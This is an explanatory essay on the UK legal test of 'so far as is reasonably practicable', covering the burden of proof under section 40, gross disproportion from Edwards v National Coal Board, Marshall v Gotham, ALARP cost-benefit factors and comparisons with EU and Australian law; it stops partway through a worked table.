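# The meaning of "reasonably practicable" in UK law, who must prove it, and what the test implies for AI developers

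## The safety duty, the offence and the terms used

The phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" limits most duties to keep people safe at work in the United Kingdom. A business under such a duty need not remove every risk. It may leave out a precaution if requiring it would be unreasonable when the risk is weighed against the precaution's cost and trouble. No general rule fixes how much a company must spend to avert a given chance of death, so judges have had to work out how to do the weighing, and since 1949 they have not all agreed. When a business stands trial for breaking the duty, it must prove that it could not reasonably have done more, whereas in most criminal trials the prosecution has to prove everything. Both rules matter to AI developers, the companies that train, test or release AI models, because the existing duties apply to employers in every trade and because a legislature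 could copy them into AI law.

### Who owes the duty

Most of the law is in the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* (the 1974 Act), the main workplace safety statute in Great Britain. Lawyers use the term "duty-holder" for the person or company on whom a safety statute places a duty, which under the 1974 Act is usually an employer.

Under section 2, an employer must ensure the health, safety and welfare at work of its employees, so far as is reasonably practicable. This includes safe machinery and ways of working, safe handling and storage of materials, training and supervision, and a safe building with safe ways in and out. Section 3 covers everyone else whom the business may affect, such as visitors, contractors, customers and neighbours. The employer must run the business so that, so far as is reasonably practicable, these people are not exposed to risks to their health or safety.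 An employer can breach section 3 even if nobody is hurt, because the duty concerns exposure to risk.

Section 6 applies to anyone who designs, makes, imports or supplies an article for use at work. The maker of a bench saw, for example, must so far as is reasonably practicable design and build it to be safe when somebody at work sets it up, uses it, cleans it or maintains it. The maker must also do the testing this requires, ensure buyers have adequate information about safe use, and take steps to update them if a serious risk is discovered later. Designers and manufacturers must also do the research needed to discover risks.

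These supplier duties cover only matters within the supplier's control and exclude risks that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. A supplier can rely on somebody else's tests where that is reasonable, and can be relieved of some or all of the main duty if the buyer promises in writing to take specified safety steps.

### Absolute, practicable and reasonably practicable

Safety statutes impose duties of three strengths. *Proving the offence*, a guide to prosecutions from the national regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains how they differ.

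Difficulty, expense and even impossibility are no defence to breaking an absolute duty. Suppose a rule provides that an employer "shall" keep a lift in working order, with no qualifying words. The employer breaks the rule when the lift fails, even if the cause was a crack that no inspection could have found.

A duty to do what is "practicable" is limited to what is possible with current knowledge and invention. For example, if a workshop must guard its saw blades so far as is practicable, it has to fit a guard, whatever the cost, if one exists that fits the saw and still lets it cut. The workshop does not break the rule if nobody has yet devised such a guard.

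A duty to do what is "reasonably practicable" is weaker, because the duty-holder may weigh the quantum of risk against the sacrifice a precaution requires. The quantum of risk is the likelihood of harm together with its gravity, and the sacrifice is the money, time and trouble the precaution would take. A café whose tiled entrance gets slippery in the rain must put down a mat and mop the floor, since both are cheap and falls are likely. It probably does not have to rebuild the entrance to prevent the one minor fall in ten years that would happen despite the mat. How far the sacrifice must outweigh the risk before the café can refuse is disputed. On the reading in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which HSE follows, the sacrifice must be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

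Whether a step was reasonably practicable is a question of fact for the court, so a verdict in one case does not settle the next. HSE notes that in *R v HTM* (2006) the Court of Appeal treated the phrase as part of the duty under sections 2, 3 and 4, not as a defence. An employer that has done everything reasonably practicable has therefore not broken the duty.

### ALARP

Engineers and regulators often speak of reducing a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The statutory words limit what the duty-holder must do, and ALARP describes the level of risk that remains once the duty-holder has done it. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, written mainly for new staff, treats the two as interchangeable except in formal legal documents, where the drafter must use the correct legal phrase. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites that could suffer a major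 industrial accident, also states that both phrases "call for the same set of tests to be applied". This is the regulator's view of the law, but a court trying a charge under the 1974 Act applies the words of the Act.

HSE gives its new staff two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is plainly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is plainly justified. For most real decisions, which fall between these extremes, HSE's inspectors mainly compare the duty-holder's precautions with recognised good practice. They use more formal methods, including cost-benefit analysis, when the work is complex, novel or highly hazardous. Someone can still die from a risk that is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), since only stopping the activity would eliminate the risk. HSE is reviewing the ALARP guidelines it published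 for inspectors in 2001, so the details of this approach may change.

### The offence, the penalties and the directors

Under section 33 of the 1974 Act, anyone who fails to meet a duty in sections 2 to 7 commits a crime, as does anyone who breaks health and safety regulations, the more detailed rules that ministers make under the Act. The wording of these offences does not refer to intention, whereas obstructing an inspector is an offence under the same section only if it is intentional.

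Schedule 3A to the 1974 Act sets the maximum penalties. For a breach of the general duties in sections 2 to 6, a court can impose up to two years' imprisonment, an unlimited fine, or both, after a trial on indictment (in England and Wales, a Crown Court jury trial). Magistrates in England and Wales can also imprison offenders, up to the general limit on their powers, and since March 2015 they can impose unlimited fines. The old £20,000 cap on fines in the lower courts still applies in Scotland. Until the schedule took effect on 16 January 2009, a breach of these duties carried only a fine.

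Under section 37 of the 1974 Act, if a company commits an offence with the consent or connivance of a director, manager or similar officer, or through that person's neglect, that person is also guilty and can be imprisoned. According to HSE's *Proceedings against director, manager, secretary or other similar officer*, consent and connivance both require knowledge, but neglect can cover a director who ought to have known the facts and did not. HSE's *Legal responsibilities of employers* warns that directors cannot avoid liability by arranging the business so that they stay ignorant.

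Job titles do not settle who is liable. In *R v Boal*, a case on matching words in a fire safety statute, a bookshop manager won his appeal because he only ran the premises from day to day. The judge said the provision was for those who decide corporate policy and was "not meant to strike at underlings". In *Armour v Skeen*, the prosecution succeeded against a council's director of roads, who had not written the safety policy that the council required for his department. Prosecutors can charge an officer without charging the company, but they must still prove that the company committed the offence. A court can also bar a convicted individual from running companies, and the Crown Court can do so for up to fifteen years.

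### Section 40 and the burden of proof

Lawyers distinguish who must prove a fact from how convincingly they must prove it. A party with the legal burden on a fact must persuade the court of it or lose on that point. A party with an evidential burden need only point to enough evidence to raise the issue, and the other side must then disprove it. For example, once the accused has pointed to some evidence of an attack, the prosecution must prove that the accused did not act in self-defence.

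The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be. The prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, so a jury should convict only if it is sure. In a civil claim the standard is the balance of probabilities, which means more likely than not. A criminal defendant who bears a legal burden has to meet only this lower standard.

The prosecution normally bears the legal burden of proving every element of an offence. Section 40 of the 1974 Act makes an exception where the duty is to do something so far as is "practicable" or "reasonably practicable". In that case it is "for the accused to prove" that any further step would have been impracticable or, where the duty is the weaker one, not reasonably practicable. The prosecution must prove that the defendant owed the duty and that people faced a material risk, meaning one that is neither trivial nor fanciful. The defendant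 must then show that, more likely than not, no further precaution was reasonably practicable.

A reverse burden is a rule that places the legal burden on a criminal defendant for a particular issue. In *R v Davies* (2002), the Court of Appeal confirmed that section 40 imposes a reverse burden and held that it is justified, though its fairness to defendants is still open to argument.

When the evidence is evenly balanced, the verdict depends on the kind of burden the defendant bears. Suppose a jury cannot decide whether a cut-off switch on a factory press would have been reasonably practicable. Under section 40 the jury must convict, because the defendant has not proved on the balance of probabilities that the switch was not reasonably practicable. If Parliament had imposed only an evidential burden, the jury would acquit, because the prosecution would have had to make it sure that the switch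 was reasonably practicable.

An employee on trial is in a better position than an employer because the prosecution must prove that the employee failed to take reasonable care. Section 7 requires employees to take reasonable care for themselves and others, but section 40 does not apply to that duty because it does not contain the words "reasonably practicable".

In practice, HSE advises its staff to present evidence of the available precautions as part of the prosecution's case, rather than wait for the employer's defence. They may lose the chance once the prosecution's case closes. Approved codes of practice also help prosecutors. Under section 17, if the prosecution proves that a defendant departed from a relevant approved code, the defendant must show that it met the legal requirement in some other way.

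### Civil claims and the 2013 reform

Most of the leading cases on "reasonably practicable" are older claims for damages, while most modern cases are prosecutions. This is because, before 1974, the phrase appeared in statutes for particular industries, such as mines and factories, and an injured worker, or the family of a worker who had died, could sue the employer for breach of the statutory duty. Judges had to interpret the phrase to decide who should receive compensation, as in *Edwards*.

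Under section 47 of the 1974 Act, nobody can sue for a breach of the general duties in sections 2 to 7, so courts interpret those sections mainly in criminal cases. The Act did not remove existing rights to sue under older statutes, so in 2011 the Supreme Court could still decide a damages claim under the Factories Act 1961, in *Baker v Quantum Clothing*. Section 47 in its earlier form also allowed claims for breach of the newer regulations unless the regulations ruled them out.

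Under section 69 of the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013*, workers cannot sue under health and safety regulations or the older safety statutes for breaches since 1 October 2013, unless new regulations expressly allow it. A minor exception covers duties within the Scottish Parliament's powers, chiefly on fire safety. The change followed a 2011 review by Professor Löfstedt. According to the official notes to the Act, he saw potential unfairness in making employers pay compensation when they had done all that was reasonable. His complaint concerned strict duties, and HSE acknowledged in assessing the reform that some regulations offered no "reasonably practicable" defence. Section 69 went further than his complaint required by also ending claims under regulations that demand only what is reasonably practicable, where an employer that had done all it reasonably could would have won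 anyway.

Workers can still sue over breaches that happened before section 69 took effect, subject to the usual time limits. The notes to the section give the example of mesothelioma, a cancer that can appear long after the exposure to asbestos that caused it. Workers can also still sue in negligence, the general law of carelessness, but they must prove that the employer failed to take reasonable care. New civil rulings on "reasonably practicable" should therefore become rarer, but the old ones remain important, and HSE still cites *Edwards*, a civil case, for the meaning of the criminal duty.

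### Binding rulings and obiter remarks

The weight of an old ruling depends partly on which court gave it. Lower courts must follow the Supreme Court, which replaced the House of Lords as the highest court in 2009, and trial courts in England and Wales must also follow the Court of Appeal. Only the reasoning a court needed to reach its result is binding. Any other remark in the judgment is obiter. Later judges may find it persuasive, especially if it comes from a senior court, but they need not follow it.

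A court might dismiss a worker's claim because the workplace was safe, and add that the missing precaution would have cost too much anyway. The ruling on safety binds lower courts, but the comment on cost is obiter, meaning it is not binding. Where several judges give separate reasons for the same result, a proposition generally binds only if a majority of the court relied on it.

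## The view that a precaution is owed unless its cost is grossly disproportionate

The strictest reading for employers requires a duty-holder to take every possible precaution unless the sacrifice far exceeds the risk that the precaution would remove. The duty-holder must pay even when a precaution costs somewhat more than the harm it prevents. HSE and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates safety on nuclear sites, both take this view. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, its October 2025 guidance for inspectors, calls gross disproportion the usual test. Both regulators rely on *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal decision on a claim over a death in a coal mine.

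### The fall at Marine Colliery

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery in South Wales, was walking along an underground roadway when a large part of its side fell and killed him. The side was very hard fireclay, and nobody had propped or lined it. It contained a hidden "glassy slant", a hard, slippery mass that does not bind to the material around it. This one was a fossilised tree. Edwards's widow sued the National Coal Board, the public body that ran the mines.

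Mrs Edwards's claim depended on two sections of the Coal Mines Act 1911. Section 49 required a mine owner to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. Section 102(8) let the owner escape civil liability if it was not reasonably practicable to avoid or prevent the breach. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a summary of the case, describes the two sections together as imposing an absolute duty, subject only to that defence, which the owner had to prove. Mrs Edwards therefore did not have to show that anyone had been careless. The side had fallen, so the road was not secure, and the Board had to prove that avoiding or preventing the breach was not reasonably practicable.

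The Board replied that the side had looked very strong and firm, with no sign of a defect. It argued that if the law required it to support this roadway, it would have to support every other roadway in every mine, at unreasonable expense.

The argument has some force. A mine owner does not know where a hidden defect is, so the fair comparison may well be between the cost of propping all such roads and the danger in all of them. Gilles (2002), in *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law*, found English judges reasoning that a defendant who should have taken a precaution in one case should have taken it in all similar cases, and that the court should therefore add up the costs and benefits across all of them.

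But the Board had not shown that the roads were similar. Some were sound, and others had fallen and needed repair. More than half already had artificial support, so the Board plainly could prop a road and often did. The court was concerned only with the roads that needed support, and the Board could not say whether this was one of them, because its officials had never considered whether supporting it was reasonably practicable. The Board lost because it had to prove its defence and had counted the cost of propping every road without assessing the risk in any particular one.

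### The formula, part by part

Lord Justice Tucker said that in every case the court must weigh the risk against the measures needed to eliminate it. He added that "the greater the risk, no doubt, the less will be the weight" given to cost. The passage still guides industry, and the UK Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association (UKOPA) quotes it at the start of its *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020).

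Tucker may have meant only that a precaution is worth more when it removes a larger risk, which is true of any weighing of cost against benefit. HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis go further, because the ratio of cost to benefit that a duty-holder must accept rises with the level of risk. Suppose that two machine guards each cost £50,000 and each prevent harm worth £20,000, but the second protects workers who already face much greater danger. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject both guards, while an inspector applying HSE's principles could require the second and not the first.

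The formula that regulators quote comes from Lord Justice Asquith. He said that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible", so an owner need not do everything engineers could do. He then described a computation.

The owner must make this computation "at a point of time anterior to the accident". This helps the owner, who can rely on how likely a fall was beforehand, and a court should not treat the danger as certain because somebody has since died. It also helps the claimant, because the owner must have looked for the danger in time to do something about it, which the Board had not done.

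The owner must weigh the amount of risk against the sacrifice a precaution involves, "whether in money, time or trouble". A precaution that is cheap to buy can therefore still be a heavy sacrifice if it stops work for a month. The legal burden is on the owner, which wins if it shows a gross disproportion between the two, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice".

Taken literally, Asquith said only that an owner wins if the disproportion is gross, not that the owner loses if the sacrifice outweighs the risk by less. HSE's guidance goes further and treats gross disproportion as the only ground for ruling out a practicable measure. This is the more natural reading, because the word "gross" would be pointless if a smaller excess were enough. But the court did not need to decide a close case, because the Board had made no computation and would have lost even under a test more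 favourable to owners.

Lord Atkin weighed cost under the 1911 Act before Asquith did. In the House of Lords case *Coltness Iron v Sharp* (1938), a mine had left machinery unguarded for a short time during repairs. Lord Atkin accepted the defence because the exposure was so brief and the time, trouble and expense of any other protection so disproportionate, though he did not use the word "grossly". Gilles points out that English judges first balanced costs explicitly and at length under these workplace statutes, and only later in ordinary negligence claims.

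### Why an employer should pay more than the harm is worth

The best argument for the test is that the employer estimates both the risk and the sacrifice, and keeps the money if it decides against the precaution, while its workers live with the danger. Even an honest employer will usually know the price of a prop better than the chance of a rockfall. If it could refuse a precaution whenever its estimate of the cost exceeded its estimate of the benefit, workers would bear the consequences of any underestimate of the risk. A wide margin protects them against such mistakes.

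The structure of the statutes also supports this view. The 1911 Act required owners to make roads secure, and the 1974 Act requires employers to *ensure* safety. Each imposes a demanding duty and then limits it. If an employer could omit any precaution that failed an ordinary cost-benefit test, it would owe little more than the reasonable care that negligence law already required.

An employer required to buy a precaution worth a third of its price has less money for a better one elsewhere, which might save more lives. Later judges have also questioned the formula, in *Marshall v Gotham* because circumstances other than cost and risk may matter, and in *Baker v Quantum Clothing* because Parliament did not write "grossly" into the statute. The case for requiring gross disproportion is strongest where the employer's estimate of the risk is least reliable.

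### How HSE applies the test

Most employers never have to do Asquith's computation. HSE tells its staff to begin with good practice, meaning standards of risk control that it recognises as satisfying the law. It agrees these standards with employers, trade associations, unions and safety professionals. An employer that applies the relevant standard properly has usually done enough. An employer that prefers another method must show that the method controls the risk at least as well.

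Good practice is a lower standard than best practice, and HSE warns its inspectors not to enforce a higher standard just because a few employers have adopted it. HSE also accepts that an old plant may not have to match a new one. ONR points out that good practice is a regulator's policy and not a rule of law. A court would probably find the regulator's opinion persuasive, but a duty-holder may satisfy the Act in some other way.

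New technology often has no established standard. HSE then expects the duty-holder to follow whatever good practice exists and ask what more it could do. HSE presumes that the duty-holder will take each further step, and requires it to justify any refusal. A few sentences of reasoning are often enough. A very expensive measure that barely reduces the risk is probably unnecessary, but the duty-holder probably has to take a cheap one that reduces the risk a great deal.

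For harder decisions, mainly in high-hazard industries, a duty-holder can express a measure's costs and benefits in money. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends a measure only if the benefits exceed the costs, but HSE requires the measure unless the costs are grossly disproportionate to the benefits. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for inspectors of major hazards, adds that the duty-holder must first subtract its own savings, such as lower plant replacement costs, from the cost of the measure. ONR says lost profit can count as a cost, but not if it was lost in a shutdown that would have happened anyway. Whether the business can afford the measure is irrelevant. HSE does not let a duty-holder rest its whole case on a cost-benefit analysis or use one to undermine established good practice.

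To decide when a disproportion is gross, analysts use a disproportion factor, which is the number of times the cost may exceed the benefit before the duty-holder can refuse. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's view, gives the rule for refusing a measure:

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

The best-known factors come from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s. According to ONR, John Locke, a former Director General of HSE, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public, and around 10 for high risks to the public. HSE's principles list these figures as the starting point for its nuclear inspectors and mention similar rules of thumb for other major hazards.

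These factors are rules of thumb. HSE has no formula for when a disproportion becomes gross and leaves that to be judged case by case. The 2004 draft put the possible factors at "upwards of 1", which is hard to reconcile with the word "gross". If a cost only slightly above the benefit can be grossly disproportionate, HSE's test is hardly stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis for the smallest risks.

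### A worked calculation

The figures in this example are invented, except the value of preventing a death. A solvent store has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploding each year, and an explosion would kill five workers. A system of gas detectors and automatic shut-off valves would cut the annual chance to 1 in 5,000 and last 25 years.

The system lowers the yearly chance of an explosion by 0.0008 (0.001 minus 0.0002). With five lives at stake, it prevents an average of 0.004 deaths a year, or 0.1 deaths over its 25-year lifetime. Across ten such stores, it would prevent an average of one death over that period.

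HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts the cost to society of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. About £1.7 million of this is for the loss of life itself, and the rest covers financial costs such as lost output. Preventing 0.1 deaths is therefore worth £226,400. The most the employer must spend is that benefit multiplied by the disproportion factor.

| Disproportion factor | Most the employer must spend | If the system costs £500,000 | If the system costs £1 million |
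|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £226,400 | May refuse | May refuse |
| 3 | £679,200 | Must install | May refuse |
| 10 | £2,264,000 | Must install | Must install |

At £500,000 the system costs about 2.2 times what it is worth. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which uses a factor of 1, but an inspector using the Sizewell B factor of 3 for workers would expect the employer to install it. At £1 million the same inspector would accept a refusal. If the explosion threatened a nearby estate and the risk was already high, the employer would have to install the system at either price under a factor of 10.

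A proper analysis would also count injuries, evacuation and damage to the store, and would discount benefits in later years because people generally prefer to have them sooner. Discounting at the effective rate of 1.5% a year that HSE recommends for health and safety benefits reduces the £226,400 to about £190,000, which changes none of the answers in the table.

The estimate of risk matters more. If the system would prevent only half as many deaths as estimated, the limit at a factor of 3 drops to £339,600 and the employer may refuse to spend £500,000. Few companies know the chance of a rare explosion to within a factor of two. HSE therefore recommends that duty-holders rerun the calculation with different assumptions, particularly when they are using it to argue against a precaution.

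### No court has fixed a factor

A court would not have to use any of these numbers. HSE acknowledges that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a cost grossly disproportionate, and ONR still found no definitive legal guidance in 2025. An employer that refuses a precaution costing four times its benefit may satisfy an inspector who uses a factor of 3, but a jury may still disagree.

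Judges have generally described risks and costs in words rather than numbers. In the negligence cases that Gilles studied, a typical judgment says that the risk was small but the possible injury serious, and that the precaution would have cost a significant but not exorbitant amount. The wording is almost the same whichever side wins. Gilles concludes that in most negligence cases it may make little practical difference whether the judge asks if the cost was disproportionate or simply balances cost against benefit.

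That may be true of a missing handrail, where the answer is obvious on either test. It is less convincing for expensive precautions against rare disasters, where companies calculate costs and benefits, and a factor of 3 or 10 can decide whether they buy the equipment. The regulator's figures may have more effect in those cases than anything a court has said, because the company must satisfy the regulator long before any trial.

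The government may change the test. In November 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which had reviewed nuclear regulation for ministers, recommended regulations under the 1974 Act that would replace gross disproportion with a test of what is "proportionate". Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, notes that the effects would reach well beyond the nuclear industry. His law firm, Burges Salmon, had proposed a test to the Taskforce that was the same in substance. In March 2026 the government accepted all 47 of the Taskforce's recommendations in principle, but it will not carry out all of them as proposed, according to Minhinick's *Building our nuclear nation*. The government promised any necessary legislation before the end of 2027.

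### The European Commission's challenge

The United Kingdom has also had to defend the phrase at the European Court of Justice, where it stressed how strict the test was. A 1989 European directive required employers to keep their workers safe and healthy in everything connected with the job, with no mention of what was reasonably practicable. In 2005 the European Commission, which enforces EU law against member states, took the United Kingdom to court, arguing that section 2 of the 1974 Act fell short of the directive. The court's judgment, *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), sets out both sides' arguments.

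The Commission accepted that no employer could provide a workplace free of all risk, but argued that the employer should remain responsible whenever a worker came to harm. The directive allowed states to relax this only for unforeseeable circumstances beyond the employer's control, or exceptional events whose consequences no amount of care could have avoided. The British defence was much wider, because an employer could escape responsibility by showing that a precaution would have cost too much. The Commission pointed to the directive's preamble, under which safety "should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations". It added that the United Kingdom and Ireland had unsuccessfully asked for the words "reasonably practicable" during the negotiations.

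The government answered that British employers were automatically guilty of a crime unless they could establish a narrow defence. An employer had to show that the sacrifice needed to avert the risk was grossly disproportionate to it, and that the risk was insignificant by comparison. The courts judged this objectively and ignored the employer's finances. The government also argued that prosecution deterred employers better than damages, which they could insure against, and that Britain had long had one of the lowest numbers of workplace accidents in Europe.

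The Court dismissed the case in June 2007. It held that the directive imposed a general duty of safety but did not require states to make employers liable without fault. Negotiators had suggested the British wording because common-law courts might read an absolute duty literally, so the rejection of that wording did not prove that the directive required liability without fault.

The Commission also failed to show that the phrase weakened the duty itself. It conceded that employers need not remove every risk, but did not clearly explain what else the duty required, apart from liability after an accident. It had to prove the infringement and could not rely on presumptions. The Court therefore did not decide that gross disproportion was the correct test, or that an employer may always weigh money against safety.

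HSE's *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007) presented the result as a firmer victory, announcing that the Court had upheld a key element of British law. McDonald, in *So far as is reasonably practicable*, was more cautious, pointing out that the Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, had also favoured dismissing the case but had doubts about how wide the defence could be. A writer for ETUI-REHS, the European trade unions' research institute, called the government's main arguments red herrings that avoided the real question, whether the phrase fitted the directive.

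The government's account is useful but limited evidence of what the phrase means in Britain. It shows that ministers regarded *Edwards* as the law in 2007. But they had a strong reason to make the defence sound narrow, because the Commission was attacking it as too generous, and a government's argument in Luxembourg does not bind a British court.

### The Australian and New Zealand definitions

The 1974 Act does not define "reasonably practicable". Section 18 of Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act, which every Australian jurisdiction except Victoria has adopted, defines it as what a duty-holder is reasonably able to do after weighing all relevant matters. These include how likely the risk is, the harm that might result, what the duty-holder knows or ought to know about the danger and how to reduce it, and whether suitable precautions are available.

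The duty-holder considers cost, "including whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk", only after assessing the risk and the possible precautions. New Zealand adopted almost the same definition in section 22 of its Health and Safety at Work Act 2015.

In these countries the words are in the statutes, so nobody can object that judges invented them. But each statute makes gross disproportion only one of several matters to weigh, and neither expressly requires a duty-holder to take every precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate. This leaves room to argue that a smaller excess of cost could sometimes justify leaving a precaution out. Victoria's Occupational Health and Safety Act 2004 lists the cost of reducing the risk among the relevant matters but does not mention gross disproportion.

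## The view that all the circumstances count, not only cost against risk

Under the Australian and New Zealand statutes, cost is one factor among several. In Britain, the main authority for reading "reasonably practicable" this way is the House of Lords' decision in *Marshall v. Gotham Co. Ld* (1954). On this reading, a court asks whether requiring a precaution would be unreasonable in all the circumstances. Cost and risk usually matter most, but the court can also consider whether the precaution would work and whether it would create new dangers. The employer does not have to show a "gross" disproportion between cost and risk.

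### The fall in the gypsum mine

A large piece of marl, a soft clay-like rock, fell from the roof of a gypsum mine and killed a miner. Regulations made in 1938 required the owners to make the roof and sides of every working place secure "so far as may be reasonably practicable". The usual method was to look for visible faults and then tap the roof with a long-handled hammer. If part of the roof sounded loose, the miners brought it down before they went on. This normally worked very well.

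Tapping could not reveal slickenside, a smooth break within the rock. The loose piece lay against the marl above it with no gap, so it sounded solid until it fell. Nobody knew how to detect slickenside, and it had not occurred for 20 years.

The only protection was to support every roof. Gypsum mines never did this, and the cost would have forced this mine to close. The claimant conceded that timber supports were not reasonably practicable. But after the accident, the owners used hydraulic props near the place of the fall and left the rock unmined where they thought the roof was thin. The claimant said they should have taken these steps earlier. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), the claimant also argued that "reasonably practicable" meant no more than "practicable", which would have made cost irrelevant.

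The trial judge held that the owners had not been negligent, but that they had broken the regulations because they could have used the hydraulic props before the accident. The Court of Appeal, in *Marshall v. Gotham Co. Ld* (1952), unanimously reversed that ruling, holding that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the fall. All five judges in the House of Lords also found for the owners, but most of them for a different reason. Lord Reid called slickenside a known danger and asked whether the precautions against it were worth taking.

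### How the judges defined the phrase

In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Jenkins defined "reasonably practicable" as whatever can be done "within the limits of what it is reasonable to do". Under this definition, an owner need only do what appears necessary and sufficient on the best assessment that could be made just before the accident. Lord Oaksey adopted the definition in the House of Lords. He also asked whether the time, trouble and expense were "disproportionate to the risk involved", without adding "grossly".

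Lord Reid said that an employer must take a practicable precaution "unless in the whole circumstances that would be unreasonable". He added that courts should not lightly reach that conclusion, since lives may be at stake. He gave four reasons why the owners did not have to use the props:

- The danger was very rare.
- The trouble and expense would have been considerable, though not prohibitive.
- The props would not have given anything like complete protection.
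- They would have given a false sense of security.

Lord Tucker, with whom Lord Cohen agreed, reasoned similarly. He thought the risk very remote and the precautions elaborate, and saw no assurance that they would have prevented this fall.

Lord Keith agreed with the Court of Appeal that the fall was unforeseeable. He doubted that any general rule could safely measure whether an employer had done its duty, and he could not accept that liability depended "solely" on the proportion between the risk and the sacrifice in money, time or trouble. His reliance on foreseeability suggests one reason. An employer cannot weigh a danger it could not have foreseen, so a court must decide what the employer should have known before it can compare the risk with the sacrifice.

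Gilles treats Lord Keith as dissenting from the use of cost-benefit balancing. That seems too strong, because Lord Keith objected to relying "solely" on proportion, which leaves room for cost to count. He also offered the view only "as at present advised", and he did not need it to decide the case, so it is obiter.

### The case for the wider reading

The regulations required what was *reasonably* practicable, and people deciding whether a step is reasonable normally consider everything relevant to it. A mine manager choosing whether to install props would want to know whether they would hold the roof, and whether the miners would stop tapping the roof once they saw the props. It would be odd for a court to ignore those questions just because they are not about money, time or trouble.

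The decision also came from a higher court than *Edwards*. In 2011 the Supreme Court cited the decision as a sign that the phrase can have a broad meaning. Neither Lord Justice Jenkins's definition nor Lord Reid's contains the word "gross". Lord Reid also excused the owners from an expense he thought they could have afforded.

However, Lord Reid expressly agreed with Lord Justice Asquith in *Edwards*, so he evidently did not think he was replacing the earlier test. Gilles reads Lord Reid's sentence about the "whole circumstances" as restating Asquith's formula in plainer words. The warning about men's lives supports this reading, since it makes the test stricter for the employer, much as the word "gross" does.

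It is an inexact translation, however. Asquith compared the size of the risk with the sacrifice needed to avert it, whereas two of Lord Reid's four reasons concern what the props would have achieved. Not all the judges in *Edwards* favoured Asquith's approach, either. Lord Justice Singleton was reluctant to let an owner rely on expense at all, and would have preferred to limit the defence to accidents that happened even though the owner had done everything reasonably possible. He accepted that cost could count because Lord Atkin had said so in *Coltness*.

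### What a balance of risk and sacrifice can include

The rarity of slickenside fits easily into Asquith's balance because it reduces the quantum of risk, and the trouble and expense of the props count as the sacrifice.

Weighing cost against risk can account for incomplete protection if the court counts only the risk that a precaution would remove. Asquith spoke of measures "necessary for averting the risk", as if they would avert all of it. But a sensible calculation would allow for partial protection, since a prop that stops half the falls is worth half as much as one that stops them all.

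A false sense of security is harder to include, because it is not a sacrifice of money, time or trouble. But if miners who trust the props tap the roof less carefully, more of them may die in ordinary roof falls, and a court can subtract those deaths from the lives the props would save. Two years later, in the negligence case *Morris v West Hartlepool*, Lord Reid described a balance wide enough to include such deaths. He set the likelihood and seriousness of an accident against the difficulty, the expense and "any other disadvantage of taking the precaution".

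Many precautions have disadvantages of this kind. In *Adams v Rhymney Valley* (2000), a council had fitted bedroom windows with locks that had removable keys. A fire killed the children and injured their parents while the keys were in the kitchen. Push-button locks would have been safer in a fire, but locks with removable keys gave better protection against burglars and against children falling out. The appeal judges disagreed about the result, but all accepted that they had to weigh these dangers against each other.

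Sometimes a precaution burdens people other than the employer. In *Latimer v AEC* (1953), a flood left an oily film on the floor of a huge factory. The employer spread three tons of sawdust, its whole supply, but could not cover every area, and a worker slipped and crushed his ankle. The trial judge thought the employer should have shut the factory. The higher courts disagreed, and Lord Justice Singleton asked how many night workers a closure would have put out of work and whether the factory's work was of national importance. A court can count such losses as part of the sacrifice only if "sacrifice" means more than the employer's money, time and trouble.

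Common practice is neither a cost nor a risk, though the fact that gypsum mines never propped their roofs may be evidence that props were expensive or the danger small. In *Morris*, Lord Reid treated practice as a separate question that came before weighing cost against risk. An employer could rely on a custom if others had followed it widely and without mishap in similar conditions. Ships did not usually fence their lower hatches at sea, because sailors rarely went near them. Sailors on the ship in *Morris* often did, so its owner could not rely on the custom.

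The relationship between the parties is also hard to weigh. Gilles discusses an argument by the legal scholar Richard Wright that English courts ask who put whom at risk, and for whose benefit. Lord Reid, for example, thought that an occupier owed less to trespassers because they had forced the relationship on the occupier. A trespasser's broken leg is as serious as a visitor's, and a fence to protect either costs the same, so a court that requires the fence only for visitors must be relying on something other than the size of the risk or the sacrifice. Gilles replies that a court can still balance costs and benefits once it has decided how strict the duty should be. That is true, but the court cannot use that balance to decide how strict the duty should be.

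### Whether the choice would change either result

The National Coal Board would have lost *Edwards* on Lord Reid's test too. It had not shown that supporting this road would have been unreasonable, and glassy slants had occurred there before, though rarely.

The owners in *Marshall* had a much better case on the facts, whichever test applied. They were also right to count the cost of protecting the whole mine. Lord Reid pointed out that slickenside was no more likely at the place of the accident than anywhere else, so a duty to use props there would have meant using them generally. The judges in *Edwards* had disagreed about how much of the mine to consider. Singleton considered only the 400-yard road where the man died, while Tucker looked primarily at that part of the mine but also at the owner's obligations as a whole.

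It is less certain that the owners could have proved *gross* disproportion, because nobody quantified the risk. An invented example shows when the choice of test could matter. Suppose slickenside kills one miner every 20 years in a large mine, and props would cost £100,000 a year. The table uses HSE's current figure of £2,264,000 for a fatal injury.

| Effect of the props | Deaths prevented a year | Value a year | Cost ÷ benefit |
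|---|---|---|---|
| They stop every fall | 0.05 | £113,200 | 0.9 |
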